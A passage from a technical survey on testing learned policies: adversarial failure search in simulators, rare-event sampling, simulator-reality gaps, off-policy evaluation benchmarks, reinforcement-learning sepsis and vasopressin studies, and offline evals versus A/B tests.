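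The logarithms add up to the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence. For example, a collision that requires two disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each gives the adversary a penalty of 4.6, while one that requires a single disturbance with a probability of 0.001 gives it a penalty of 6.9. The adversary chooses the first collision, which is ten times as likely.

Sitorus and colleagues applied the method to a simulated ship with a collision-avoidance system. The adversary steered two other ships by choosing up to five waypoints for each. It caused a collision in 68 of the 100 traffic situations it had trained on. An earlier version of the method, with only one hostile ship, had found near misses but no collisions.

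The researchers then changed the avoidance system so that it turned to port instead of starboard. The same adversary caused collisions in only 19 of the 100 situations, but after they retrained it against both versions of the system, it caused collisions in 55. Most of the apparent improvement in safety arose because the adversary had not been trained against the new version.

The search found collisions that smoothly steered hostile ships could cause, which may differ from the most likely collisions in real traffic. Its reward encouraged the hostile ships to steer towards an interception and penalised abrupt changes of course, using an assumed normal distribution. The study didn't take the probabilities of disturbances from traffic records. None of these figures is a collision rate at sea, because real ships don't try to hit each other.

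### Why the worst failure found is not a bound

The true worst case is at least as bad as the worst case a search finds, and may be far worse. A team that stopped after the search with one hostile ship would have reported near misses as the worst outcome.

A search can also miss a failure that another search finds easily. Sitorus and colleagues trained adversaries with three different learning algorithms. In one traffic situation, the ship under test was much faster than the others, and two of the adversaries never caught it. The third succeeded by setting off at a wider angle, then turning sharply. In another situation, the third adversary failed and the other two caused collisions. Sitorus and colleagues mention, as one criterion, deeming a system safe if a finite search finds no failures. By that criterion, whether the ship was judged safe in these two situations would depend on which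 algorithm the tester chose.

Even knowing the most likely failure is little help in estimating how often failures occur. Suppose the most likely sequence of events leading to a crash has a probability of one in a million, and a million other such sequences each have a probability of one in a billion. The total probability of a crash is then about one in a thousand, a thousand times that of the most likely sequence.

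Some simulated failures don't count against the policy, because no driver could have avoided them. A method by Li and colleagues uses braking distances and acceleration to calculate the hardest situations that a car could still handle, and then checks whether the software handles them. Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, asked 21 people who work on automated driving at one car maker to judge 17 studies of testing methods, including this one, which they considered highly valuable.

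They were more doubtful about methods that search only for rule violations, because the resulting scenarios can be unrealistic and hard to interpret. They also questioned tests that alter individual pixels, since a real camera may never record such an image. But they recognised the problem in a study that put a specially designed pattern on a simulated pedestrian's clothing, because in their own work the colour of someone's clothes had sometimes caused the software to miss the person partly or completely.

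The practitioners, all from a single company, rated the completeness of testing as one of their two most important questions. The other was how to generate critical scenarios. Song and colleagues searched for studies on both and found 16 relevant ones on generating scenarios, but only one on judging whether testing is complete.

### How many runs a rare failure takes

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is plain sampling, in which the tester draws disturbances at their normal frequencies, runs the simulator many times and counts the failures. If the policy fails with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing no failures in N independent runs is (1 − p)^N. For a failure rate of one in a million, this chance falls to 5% after about 3 million runs, so a tester who sees no failures in that many runs can report one in a million as a 95% upper bound on the simulated failure rate.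 If one run fails, the tester needs about 4.7 million runs in total to report the same bound.

Estimating the rate itself takes far more. The standard error of the estimate, as a share of the true rate, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pN}}.$$

Reducing the relative standard error to 10% when p is one in a million takes about 100 million runs. If each run takes one second on a single computer, 3 million runs take 35 days and 100 million take more than three years.

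Some applications need even lower failure rates. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites a threshold of one failure in a billion flight hours for aircraft. Plain sampling would need about 3 billion simulated flight hours without a failure, or 340,000 years, to support that rate.

The results of the runs apply only to the policy tested. If developers change the policy because of a failure, they need new runs for the new version. Repeating this until some version passes also brings back the problem of testing many candidates.

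### Sampling more of the dangerous conditions

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur and giving those runs a smaller weight. Suppose a strong gust hits a delivery drone in one run out of 100,000 and one gust in ten causes a crash, so the crash rate is one in a million. If the tester puts a gust into half of the runs, about 5% of them end in a crash, and each crash has a weight of 0.00001 / 0.5 = 0.00002. The weighted average is still one in a million, but estimating it with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 1,900 runs instead of 100 million.

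The method's weakness is that the tester has to know which conditions are dangerous. Suppose the drone also crashes in four runs per million without any gust, for a reason nobody has thought of. The true crash rate is then five in a million. But 1,900 runs have only a 0.4% chance of including one of these gust-free crashes, so the tester will almost always get an estimate of about one in a million, with a small standard error.

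A guaranteed bound has to allow for crashes that the tester hasn't found. In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) draw a share α of the runs from a region where failures seem likely and the rest from the nominal distribution. No importance weight can then exceed W = 1/(1 − α), so they can use the empirical Bernstein inequality, with W as the range, to compute an upper bound on the failure rate.

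In the drone example, W is 2. With 1,900 runs and a permitted error rate of 5%, the term containing the range is about 0.009 alone, which is 9,000 times the crash rate due to gusts. If gusts were the only cause of crashes, this bound would need about 17 million runs to show that the rate is below two in a million, while plain sampling would typically need about 6 million. So in this example, importance sampling greatly reduces the number of runs needed to estimate the crash rate but increases the number needed for a guaranteed bound.

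The method does better when failures are more common. Dietrich and colleagues tested it on a simulated four-rotor drone that had to stay between two heights, using a million runs, α = 0.15 and a permitted error rate of one in a million. The true failure rate was about 0.0137. The method gave a bound of 0.0138, and plain sampling gave 0.0143. In a second test, a car had to brake behind another, and the true failure rate was 0.00845. The gap between the method's bound and the true rate shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of runs, compared with 1/√N for plain sampling. Both failure rates are around 1%, so the experiments don't show that the bound is useful for failures as rare as one in a million.

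No sampling scheme can avoid this difficulty completely. If an unknown type of failure could occur anywhere in normal use, ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about 3 million normal runs without a failure. He and colleagues suggest replacing part of the sampling with formal proof. If a proof showed that the policy never fails in conditions that make up 99% of normal use, the tester would only need to sample the other 1%. An overall failure rate of one in a million corresponds to one in 10,000 within that 1%, so about 30,000 runs without a failure would be enough. He and colleagues acknowledge that such proofs are very hard for complex AI systems in complex surroundings.

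Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) combined importance sampling with a learned adversary in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They trained the cars around a test vehicle to make hostile manoeuvres at critical moments. Most of a drive is uneventful and teaches the adversary nothing, so they removed those steps from the training data. They then reweighted the results to represent normal traffic, and reported that the method made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

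### Reaching a rare failure in steps

Subset simulation breaks a rare failure into a series of more common events. It needs a score that shows how close each run came to failure, such as the smallest gap between two cars. If a crash has a probability of one in a million, the tester can reach it in six steps of one tenth:

1. Simulate several thousand normal runs, and find the gap that only the closest tenth of them fall below. Suppose it is 8 metres.
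2. Start from the runs below 8 metres and make small random changes to their disturbances. Accept or reject the changes in such a way that the new runs represent normal traffic with a gap below 8 metres.
3. Find the gap that only the closest tenth of these runs fall below, perhaps 5 metres, and repeat until the threshold is a crash.

The probability of a crash is the product of the probabilities at each step, 0.1⁶, or one in a million. In practice, the last step usually has a different probability, since the tester doesn't know the crash rate in advance.

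If the N runs in each step were independent, each step's estimate would have a relative standard error of 3/√N, and the product of the six estimates would have one of about 7.3/√N. A standard error of 10% would take about 5,400 runs per step, or 32,400 in total. The runs in later steps are not independent, because each is a slight variation on another. But even if that multiplied the number of runs needed by ten, the total would be about 324,000 instead of 100 million.

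The score has to guide the search towards the failures that matter. If the software sometimes freezes and causes a crash from a normal distance, the first step may discard most of the runs that would have led to that crash. Because the search makes only small changes, it can also get stuck near one type of crash and never reach another.

Song and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Ji and colleagues that applied subset simulation to driving. The researchers learned the distribution of traffic situations from records of real cars following each other, then used the method to generate increasingly dangerous versions of those situations and estimate the probability of failure. The practitioners said their company already used similar techniques, but that the large number of variables in a traffic scene was a serious limitation.

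The same estimation problem arises with language models, but without an obvious score. A model acting as an agent either deletes a database or doesn't, and in most harmless runs there is no sign of how close it came to doing so. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) keep the prompt fixed and estimate how often the model's random choice of words leads to a specified event. They point out that finding a prompt that triggers a failure doesn't show how often the failure occurs.

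The method is importance sampling with a modified copy of the model. Training changes the copy's parameters until the event becomes common, using a separate signal that gives feedback even before the event has occurred. The importance weights can become unstable, so training tracks the effective sample size and keeps the copy closer to the original when necessary.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion, using models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. They chose events whose true probabilities they could estimate independently. For the rarest events in one group, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even when training is counted. An alternative that makes small random changes to the text, guided by a score, never produced any event with a probability below about one in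 100,000.

The estimates are still rough. For events rarer than one in 10 million, estimates from 128 samples of the smaller model had an average 95th-percentile error of 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. If the estimate is one in 100 million, the true rate could therefore be about one in 6 million. Over a billion uses, the model would then fail about 160 times instead of 10.

### The gap between simulator and reality

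All these methods estimate failures in the simulator. He and colleagues show that the real failure rate is at most the sum of four terms: the failure rate in the simulated runs, the sampling error, the error from modelling the system wrongly, and the error from modelling its surroundings wrongly. More runs reduce only the sampling error.

For example, suppose a car crashes on 10% of trips on icy roads and never otherwise. If one in 100,000 simulated trips is on icy roads, but one in 10,000 real trips is, the simulated crash rate is one in a million and the real rate is ten in a million. Running 100 million simulated trips would give the tester a precise estimate of the simulated rate, which is only a tenth of the real one.

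Small errors at each step can also add up over a long trajectory. Hossain, Basher and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained*, give a standard bound on the simulator gap, the difference between a policy's value in the simulator and in reality:

$$|V_{\text{real}}(\pi)-V_{\text{sim}}(\pi)|\le\frac{2\gamma R\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

R is the largest possible size of a reward. The transition error ε is the largest possible difference between the simulated and real probabilities of any set of next states. This error changes the share of discounted time the policy spends in each state, by at most 2γε/(1 − γ) in total. The policy's value therefore changes by at most that amount times R/(1 − γ).

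With γ = 0.99 and a transition error of 1%, the bound is 198R. If rewards lie between 0 and R, no policy can be worth more than 100R, so the bound gives no information. If rewards can be as low as −R, the gap could be up to 200R, so the bound rules out almost nothing. To limit the gap to 10R, the transition error would have to be about 0.05%.

The bound is loose, but a 1% error in the simulator can still cause a large error in the estimated value. Suppose a robot earns R at every step in the simulator and never falls, while in reality it has a 1% chance of falling at each step and earns nothing afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.99, its value is 100R in the simulator and about 50R in reality.

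Developers often try to protect against the gap between simulation and reality by varying the simulator's physics or adding an adversary during training. Khor and Weng (2025), in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, argue that neither guarantees good performance in reality. A policy that can handle harsh conditions may still do badly in the milder ones it meets in deployment. They propose ranking walking policies by their worst expected reward over state distributions close to the simulated one, and report that this helped them choose policies for a real robot.

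The proof that this ranking is at least as reliable as the simulator's own assumes that shifting weight towards bad outcomes always reduces the variance. That is false when bad outcomes are rare. For example, if the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, raising the failure rate from 1% to 10% increases the variance from 0.0099 to 0.09.

### Correcting the simulator with real trials

A few real trials can measure the gap directly. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) does this with prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that uses a small number of real results to correct a large number of predictions. The tester draws n + N situations at random, simulates all of them, and also runs a random n of them in reality. The estimate of real performance is

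$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_{i=n+1}^{n+N}f(\tilde X_i)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i-f(\tilde X_i)\big),$$

where Yᵢ is the real result in situation i and f(X̃ᵢ) is the result in a simulated copy of it. The second sum corrects the simulator's average error. The correction resembles the one in PERRY, but the real trials use the candidate policy itself, so they need no importance weights and no overlap with an old policy.

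Simulation helps only if it agrees with reality trial by trial. Suppose a robot succeeds in 42 of 50 real trials, while the simulator predicts 45 successes in the same situations and a 90% success rate over 10,000 others. The corrected estimate is 0.90 − 0.06 = 0.84, the same as from the real trials alone. Its precision depends on how often the paired results differ:

| Evidence | Estimate | Standard error | 95% lower bound |
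|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation alone | 0.90 | 0.003 | 0.895 |
| 50 real trials alone | 0.84 | 0.052 | 0.755 |
| Corrected simulation, 3 pairs differ | 0.84 | 0.034 | 0.785 |
| Corrected simulation, 11 pairs differ | 0.84 | 0.066 | 0.732 |

These bounds use a normal approximation. If only three pairs differ, the simulator is worth more than doubling the number of real trials. If 11 differ, the simulator is little better than guessing which trials will succeed, and the tester would do better to ignore it. The bound from simulation alone is much too high because it doesn't account for the gap between simulation and reality.

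*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same estimate to robots that handle objects, with scores anywhere between 0 and 1. Its confidence intervals are valid for any number of trials. It computes one interval for the correction and another for the simulated average, then adds their endpoints. It assigns about 90% of the permitted error rate to the correction, because having so few real trials makes the correction by far the less certain of the two.

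The guarantee depends on how the tester conducts the real trials. In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) advise fixing the number of trials and the rule for choosing situations before testing begins. Running trials until enough succeed would invalidate an ordinary bound, as would a change in conditions during testing, such as fading daylight.

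Real trials can correct a simulated success rate, but a few of them can't confirm that disasters are rare. If the simulator and reality agree in all 50 trials, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence. A simulated failure rate of one in a million would then be compatible with a real one of nearly 6%. Without further assumptions, lowering that bound on disagreement to one in a million would take about 3 million paired trials with no disagreements.

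### Combining evidence from logs and simulation

A team may use logs to show that a policy performs well on average, and a simulator to show that it rarely fails badly. Suppose each claim has an error rate of 2.5%. The probability that at least one is wrong is at most 2.5% + 2.5% = 5%, even if the two errors are related. If the errors are independent, the probability is 4.94%, only slightly below that bound.

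The stricter error rates require more data. In the two-decision example, the log must contain about 1,800 trajectories instead of 1,280 for the bound to reach the baseline of 0.72, under the same approximations as before. The simulator must complete about 3.7 million runs without a failure instead of 3 million. If simulation takes little compute, the team can assign the simulator a smaller share of the error. With 4% for the log and 1% for the simulator, the log must contain only about 1,450 trajectories, while the number of simulated runs rises to 4.6 million.

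The two claims can also feed into a single calculation. Suppose that a success is worth 1, that a disaster costs 10,000, and that the log contains no disasters. If the log supports a success rate of at least 0.75 and the simulator supports a disaster rate of at most one in a million, the policy's net value is at least 0.75 − 10,000 × 0.000001 = 0.74. This conclusion has an error rate of at most 5%, but only if the assumptions behind both claims hold:

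| Claim | Source | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of at least 0.75 | Log | Overlap, sequential ignorability, stationarity, no interference, correct records |
| Disaster rate of at most one in a million | Simulation | Independent runs, realistic frequencies of dangerous conditions, accurate models of the policy and its surroundings |

The 5% chance of error accounts only for bad luck in sampling. If doctors chose the logged treatments for unrecorded reasons, or if the simulator leaves out a type of pump failure, the conclusion can be wrong far more often. Instead of assuming the simulator is accurate, the team can explicitly allow for the gap between it and reality, but 50 real trials would not be enough to rule out a disaster rate of nearly 6%. If each disaster counts as a loss of 10,000, the expected loss could be almost 600 per trajectory.

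A simulator and an off-policy estimate can both be wrong for the same reason, because developers often fit the simulator to the log they use for the estimate. If a hidden cause made a useless drug look effective in the log, the drug will probably look effective in the simulator too. Agreement between the simulator and the estimate is then weak evidence that either is right. A simulator based on separate knowledge, such as laboratory measurements of how the body absorbs the drug, would be a better check.

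## How well the estimates have matched real outcomes

Checking the accuracy of an off-policy estimate requires running the policy and measuring its true value. This is easy in a simulator, so most of the evidence comes from simulated tasks. Medical researchers have rarely been able to run the policies they evaluated. Online services regularly run live experiments, so they can compare their predictions with the results.

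### Scoring an estimator

Suppose that the current policy is worth 0.72, and that a team has four candidates, all of them slightly worse. Two estimation methods give these results:

| Candidate | True value | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.69 |

Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*, score methods in three ways:

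- **Absolute error** is the distance between the estimate and the true value. It averages 0.08 for method 1 and about 0.018 for method 2.
- **Rank correlation** compares the order of the estimates with the order of the true values. Method 1 scores a perfect 1, while method 2 scores 0.8 because it swaps C and D.
- **Regret@k** takes the k candidates with the highest estimates and measures how far the best of them falls short of the best candidate overall. With k = 1, method 1 picks D and has no regret. Method 2 picks C and has a regret of 0.02.

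Method 1 scores better on two of the three measures, but it would lead the team to replace a policy worth 0.72 with one worth 0.70. Method 2 would correctly keep the current policy. Rank correlation and regret compare the candidates only with each other, so adding 0.08 to every estimate changes neither measure. The baseline usually comes from a plain average of logged returns, which doesn't have that error. Estimating the baseline with method 1 as well would help only if the error were the same size for both policies, but it is often larger for a policy that differs more from the logged behavior.

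Absolute error treats overestimates and underestimates alike, but only an overestimate can make a safety test accept a bad policy. Squared error can make an improvement look larger than it is. *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that pays experts or language models to judge what would have happened under actions missing from the log. In two simulated settings, this reduced the mean squared error by 20.58% and 10.77%, but the root mean squared error, which better reflects the typical size of an error, fell by only about 11% and 6%.

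Checking a lower confidence bound, unlike a point estimate, means measuring how often it exceeds the true value across fresh logs. If the actual rate is 5%, a test on 100 logs estimates it with a standard error of about two percentage points. Few organisations have 100 separate logs and a known true value, so researchers run this test in simulators. The two large benchmarks of 2021 scored only point estimates.

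### The benchmarks of 2021

In *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Voloshin, Le and colleagues tested 33 methods in eight simulated environments, from small graphs to the Atari driving game Enduro. Four methods used only importance weights, eight estimated values more directly, and 21 combined the two approaches. The researchers varied the horizon from 2 to 1,000 decisions, how much the two policies differed, and whether the methods received simple coordinates or raw pixels. Every policy gave every action a nonzero probability, so overlap always held.

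Each true value came from 10,000 runs, and each experiment was repeated ten times. The main score was the mean squared error divided by the square of the true value, which makes results from different environments comparable but exaggerates errors when the true value is close to zero.

No method or class of methods was consistently best. Fitted Q evaluation did best among the direct methods when data were scarce. A method based on visitation ratios was highly competitive when horizons were long and the policies were very different, but only in small problems with a table of states. With pixel inputs, it could do worse than other direct methods. Among the four weighting methods, per-decision weights with self-normalisation tended to be the most accurate. Precup and colleagues had found in 2000 that the same combination worked fairly poorly, so a ranking of estimators on one set of problems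 may not hold on another.

Fu and colleagues focused on harder tasks, mostly with simulated robots, and evaluated 10 to 96 policies in each. In one group of tasks, the data came from learning agents at all stages of training, and the policies were trained on the same data, so coverage was good. In the other group, some data came from random exploration or a few human demonstrations, and the policies were trained separately.

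The rank correlation between the estimates and true values was 0.69 in the group with good coverage and 0.25 in the other group. If the estimates and true values were jointly normal, an evaluator comparing two randomly chosen policies would rank them correctly about 75% of the time in the first group and 58% in the second, compared with 50% by guessing.

No method came close to perfect on any measure. Fitted Q evaluation and learned models clearly beat the methods that rely on weights when coverage was good. When coverage was poorer, fitted Q evaluation still had the lowest absolute error and regret, but importance sampling and doubly robust estimates ranked the policies better.

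The methods also failed in different ways. On some tasks, a learned model gave all the policies similar values. Fitted Q evaluation sometimes severely overestimated poor policies, which is the most dangerous error when the estimate is used to decide whether to deploy. In mazes where a four-legged robot had to reach a goal, no method had low absolute error, and only importance sampling had a rank correlation consistently above zero.

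### Choosing an estimator without knowing the answer

If no method is always best, the team has to choose one, along with settings such as the size of a neural network. It can't choose by comparing predictions on held-out data, as it would for an ordinary prediction task, because held-out logs don't contain the candidate policy's returns. Su, Srinath and Krishnamurthy (2020) point out in *Adaptive Estimator Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation* that estimating a method's error is itself off-policy evaluation. Voloshin and colleagues called tuning impractical for the same reason and kept each method's settings fixed within an environment.

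Su and colleagues get around this by using only the random error of each estimator, which is easy to measure. Their procedure, SLOPE, puts the estimators in order from the least biased to the least variable and gives each one an interval for its random error. For example:

| Estimator | Interval |
|---|---|
| 1 (least biased) | 0.80 ± 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.76 ± 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.74 ± 0.05 |
| 4 (least variable) | 0.60 ± 0.025 |

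The first three intervals all contain 0.75, so those estimators could all be nearly unbiased. The fourth interval doesn't overlap with the third, which suggests that estimator 4 is biased. SLOPE therefore picks estimator 3, the most precise one that is compatible with all those before it.

In experiments on two of Voloshin and colleagues' environments, SLOPE was about as accurate as importance sampling or a value model, whichever was better. The theoretical guarantee is much looser, limiting SLOPE's error to at most 18 times the best error bound on the list of estimators when each interval is half as wide as the one before. SLOPE also can't detect an error that all the estimators share, such as the effect of a hidden cause, because their intervals would still overlap.

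Choosing between Q-functions is harder. An obvious approach is to check each one's predictions a single step ahead on held-out records, but this can favour the wrong function even with unlimited data. Suppose a treatment leaves half of patients stable and half unstable, and that all the stable patients then recover and none of the others do:

| Prediction | Correct function | Wrong function |
|---|---|---|
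| At treatment | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Once stable | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Once unstable | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Mean squared one-step error | 0.125 | 0.0625 |

The correct function predicts 0.5 at treatment, then 1 or 0 one step later. The score counts this change of 0.5 as an error every time, although it is only due to chance. The wrong function's predictions change less between steps, so it scores better.

In October 2026, van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, proposed comparing the functions in pairs. For functions Qᵢ and Qⱼ, the evaluator computes an average over n held-out records:

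$$M_{ij}=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big[Q_i(s_t,a_t)-Q_j(s_t,a_t)\big]\big[Q_i(s_t,a_t)-r_t-\gamma\,Q_i(s'_t,\pi_e)\big].$$

The second bracket is the one-step error of Qᵢ. The formula doesn't square this error, so chance fluctuations average out. The first bracket gives more weight to situations where the two functions disagree. If Qⱼ is correct, the first bracket equals the error in Qᵢ, so a large average shows that Qᵢ is wrong.

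The evaluator computes this for each function against every rival, takes the absolute value, and subtracts a penalty that grows with the square of the difference between the two functions. Each function's score is its largest result, and the evaluator picks the function with the lowest score. In the example, M is 0 for the correct function and about 0.031 for the wrong one before subtracting the penalty, which is the same for both.

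Van der Laan and colleagues prove that the function their tournament selects has an error close to that of the best candidate, even if no candidate is correct. The simplest version needs a technical condition on the Bellman equation under the logged data. A second version avoids this condition by weighting the records with visitation ratios, which must be estimated. A third version chooses between estimates of those ratios. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the simplest version was often more accurate than a similar tournament from 2025, and on the DeepOPE benchmark the two performed about equally well.

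This makes tuning far less arbitrary, but the winner is only the best of the functions entered, and all of them may be poor.

### The sepsis policy of 2018

Off-policy evaluation is especially hard in medicine because horizons are long, doctors' action probabilities are unknown, and researchers cannot simply run the candidate policy to see what happens. The best-known example is the AI Clinician, published in 2018, a policy for giving intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) to patients with sepsis. A follow-up paper, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), presents it as a demonstration that reinforcement learning can make useful treatment recommendations from intensive-care data. The 2018 evaluation included records from other hospitals, but it was entirely retrospective.

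Criticism of this kind of evaluation began in 2018, when *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* tested four estimators, including doubly robust ones, on a sepsis problem and judged methods based on importance sampling unreliable for it. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) notes that even doubly robust estimators depend on the effective sample size after weighting.

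The learned policies may themselves be dangerous. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) describes a 2019 critique of Q-learning for sepsis. Severely ill patients often die whatever doctors do, so common treatments have consistently low rewards for these patients. A rare treatment has few records, so its estimated value may be high by chance. If it is, the algorithm recommends that treatment to the sickest patients.

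*Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) gives the example of a policy that withholds treatment from every critical patient, which off-policy evaluation can fail to identify as harmful. Suppose a log has 800 mild patients, of whom 760 survive, and 200 critical patients, all treated, of whom 100 survive. The policy would never have treated the critical patients, so their weights are zero. A self-normalised estimate therefore uses only the mild patients and gives a survival rate of 95%, compared with 86% under the doctors. If every critical patient would die without treatment, the policy's true survival rate is 76%.

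Ordinary importance sampling would give 76% in this example, but medical studies often use the self-normalised version. The example comes from researchers who decided not to use statistical off-policy evaluation.

### Several estimators on the same records

One way to check an estimate is to see whether several estimators agree. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) did this for AI Clinician II, which scored higher than both the doctors and the original AI Clinician under three estimators. But two of the three used the same fitted value function, so an error in it would affect both. The study also capped each trajectory's weight at 10 billion, which is high enough that one patient could outweigh all the others.

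The stroke study described earlier, *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, shows how few patients such an estimate may depend on. One of its policies had an effective sample size of 93.6 out of 44,894 patients, or 0.21%, and the largest weight was about 10¹⁵. The researchers required a doubly robust estimate and fitted Q evaluation to agree within 0.02. The two differed by 0.055 with the standard reward and by 0.007 with a reward adjusted for confounding. Their agreement provides limited reassurance, because the doubly robust estimate starts from a value model, and capping the weights at 10 reduces the correction to that model.

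In *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine*, Weng, Lee and colleagues (August 2026) reported results from four estimators side by side for policies that adjust mechanical ventilators. They used records from about 10,000 intensive-care stays, with a decision every four hours for up to three days. They asked whether a policy learns better when it is also given doctors' and nurses' notes, after software has separated new text from text copied from earlier notes. They tried separating the text by whole sentences and by using numerical summaries of the notes.

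| Estimated gain over a policy without notes | Sentences | Numerical summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Self-normalised importance sampling | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Doubly robust, self-normalised | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Learned model of the patients | 0.75 | 0.73 |

All eight gains are positive, with 95% intervals that exclude zero, and the sentence method ranks first under every estimator. The sizes differ by a factor of almost three in the first column and six in the second. A hospital that required a gain of at least 0.5 would accept the sentence method under two estimators and reject it under the other two. For policies that used the raw notes, whether there was any gain depended on the estimator. The learned model gave a positive estimate, while the intervals from the other three included zero.

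The four estimates also use the same records, and two of them use the same fitted Q-function. The reward measured blood oxygen and penalised aggressive ventilator settings, so even a perfect estimate wouldn't show whether more patients survive. Weng and colleagues compared learned policies with each other, so agreement on the ranking is useful. They acknowledge that the results are not direct evidence of clinical benefit.

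### When to start vasopressin

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) covers a much narrower decision. Patients with septic shock usually receive norepinephrine first, and doctors then decide when to add a second drug, vasopressin. The researchers trained a rule on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals, with one decision per hour for up to 120 hours. They tested it on 628 other patients from the same hospitals and on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

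In the other hospitals' records, the rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, while doctors did so in 31%. Self-normalised importance sampling estimated the rule's reward at 31 points above the doctors', with a 95% interval from 15 to 52. The reward combined death with measurements such as blood pressure and lactate, so the 31-point difference isn't a number of lives saved. In the 628 patients from the original hospitals, the interval ran from −48 to 129.

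In a second analysis, which examined deaths directly, the odds of dying were 19% lower when doctors' actions matched the rule, after adjustment for recorded differences (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91).

Testing on other hospitals' records is a strength, since a rule that only fitted quirks of five hospitals would probably have failed there. But it doesn't protect against a bias all the hospitals share. If doctors everywhere start vasopressin early in patients who are getting good care in other ways, early vasopressin will look beneficial in every dataset.

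The researchers calculated that a hidden cause could explain the whole result if it was associated with both following the rule and survival by a factor of 1.46. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, consider the result only moderately robust, and note that the records lacked some obvious possible causes, such as whether patients had received the right antibiotics. As one check, the study's researchers tested whether following the rule was associated with death in odd rather than even hours. They found no association, but a hidden difference in severity would affect odd and even hours alike, so the check could hardly have detected one.

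The result also depended on modelling choices, and was no longer statistically significant with two-hour decisions, with equal weights for the parts of the reward, or with a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99. Exact agreement between doctors and the rule was also rare. Of the 2,362 patients who received vasopressin and for whom the rule recommended it, only 338 received it in the recommended hour.

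Murray and colleagues raise two more objections. First, the study compared its learned rule with simple rules that start vasopressin later than current guidelines suggest, such as waiting until norepinephrine reaches 0.7 µg/kg/min. A simple rule with an earlier threshold might do as well. Second, randomised trials of vasopressin-type drugs have found at most a small effect on mortality (relative risk 0.95, interval 0.87 to 1.04). Those trials tested the drug rather than its timing, so they don't contradict the study, but they are a reason for caution.

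Nobody had tested the rule prospectively when the study appeared, and Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomised trials before bedside use. According to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*, the team plans to use the model in clinical settings. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, critical-care physician Natalie Achamallah said the study doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians.

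*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes VASSPR, a randomised trial that assigns hospitals to start vasopressin when other vasopressors reach the equivalent of either 0.1 or 0.4 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine. The learned rule typically started vasopressin at 0.20 and doctors at 0.37. Better outcomes at the lower threshold would support starting earlier, but they wouldn't show that a learned rule is better than a fixed one.

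### Offline tests and live experiments

Online services can check their predictions with A/B tests, which give random groups of users the old or the new version and often take days or weeks. In November 2026, Spotify published Schultzberg's *When Can You Ship on Offline Evals Alone?*, which analyzes when teams that build products on language models could skip A/B tests and rely on offline evals. In an offline eval, a team runs the new version on a fixed set of prompts, often with another language model grading the answers.

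Off-policy evaluation uses the recorded responses of real users to estimate the online metric itself. An offline eval involves no users and measures something else, such as the share of answers that a judge considers correct. The company therefore has to learn how eval scores relate to the online metric from past changes that went through both an eval and an A/B test.

Noise in both measurements can make a strong relationship look weak. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, works through a hypothetical customer-support agent, where differences in the true eval effect explain 60% of the variation in the true online effect. The true eval effects have a variance of 4 and measurement adds 1, so 80% of the observed variance is real. The true online effects have a variance of 0.09 and the A/B tests add another 0.09, so 50% is real. A team that ignores the noise would find

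$$0.8\times0.5\times0.6=0.24,$$

and might drop a useful eval because it seems to explain only 24%. The same would happen to a company that compared its past off-policy estimates with A/B results.

The remedy is to subtract the known noise variances before calculating the relationship. In simulations with 200 past changes, equal amounts of noise and signal, and a true figure of 50%, the uncorrected estimate was too low by 37 percentage points on average. The corrected estimate was too high by 3 on average, but its typical error in a single set of 200 was 17 percentage points.

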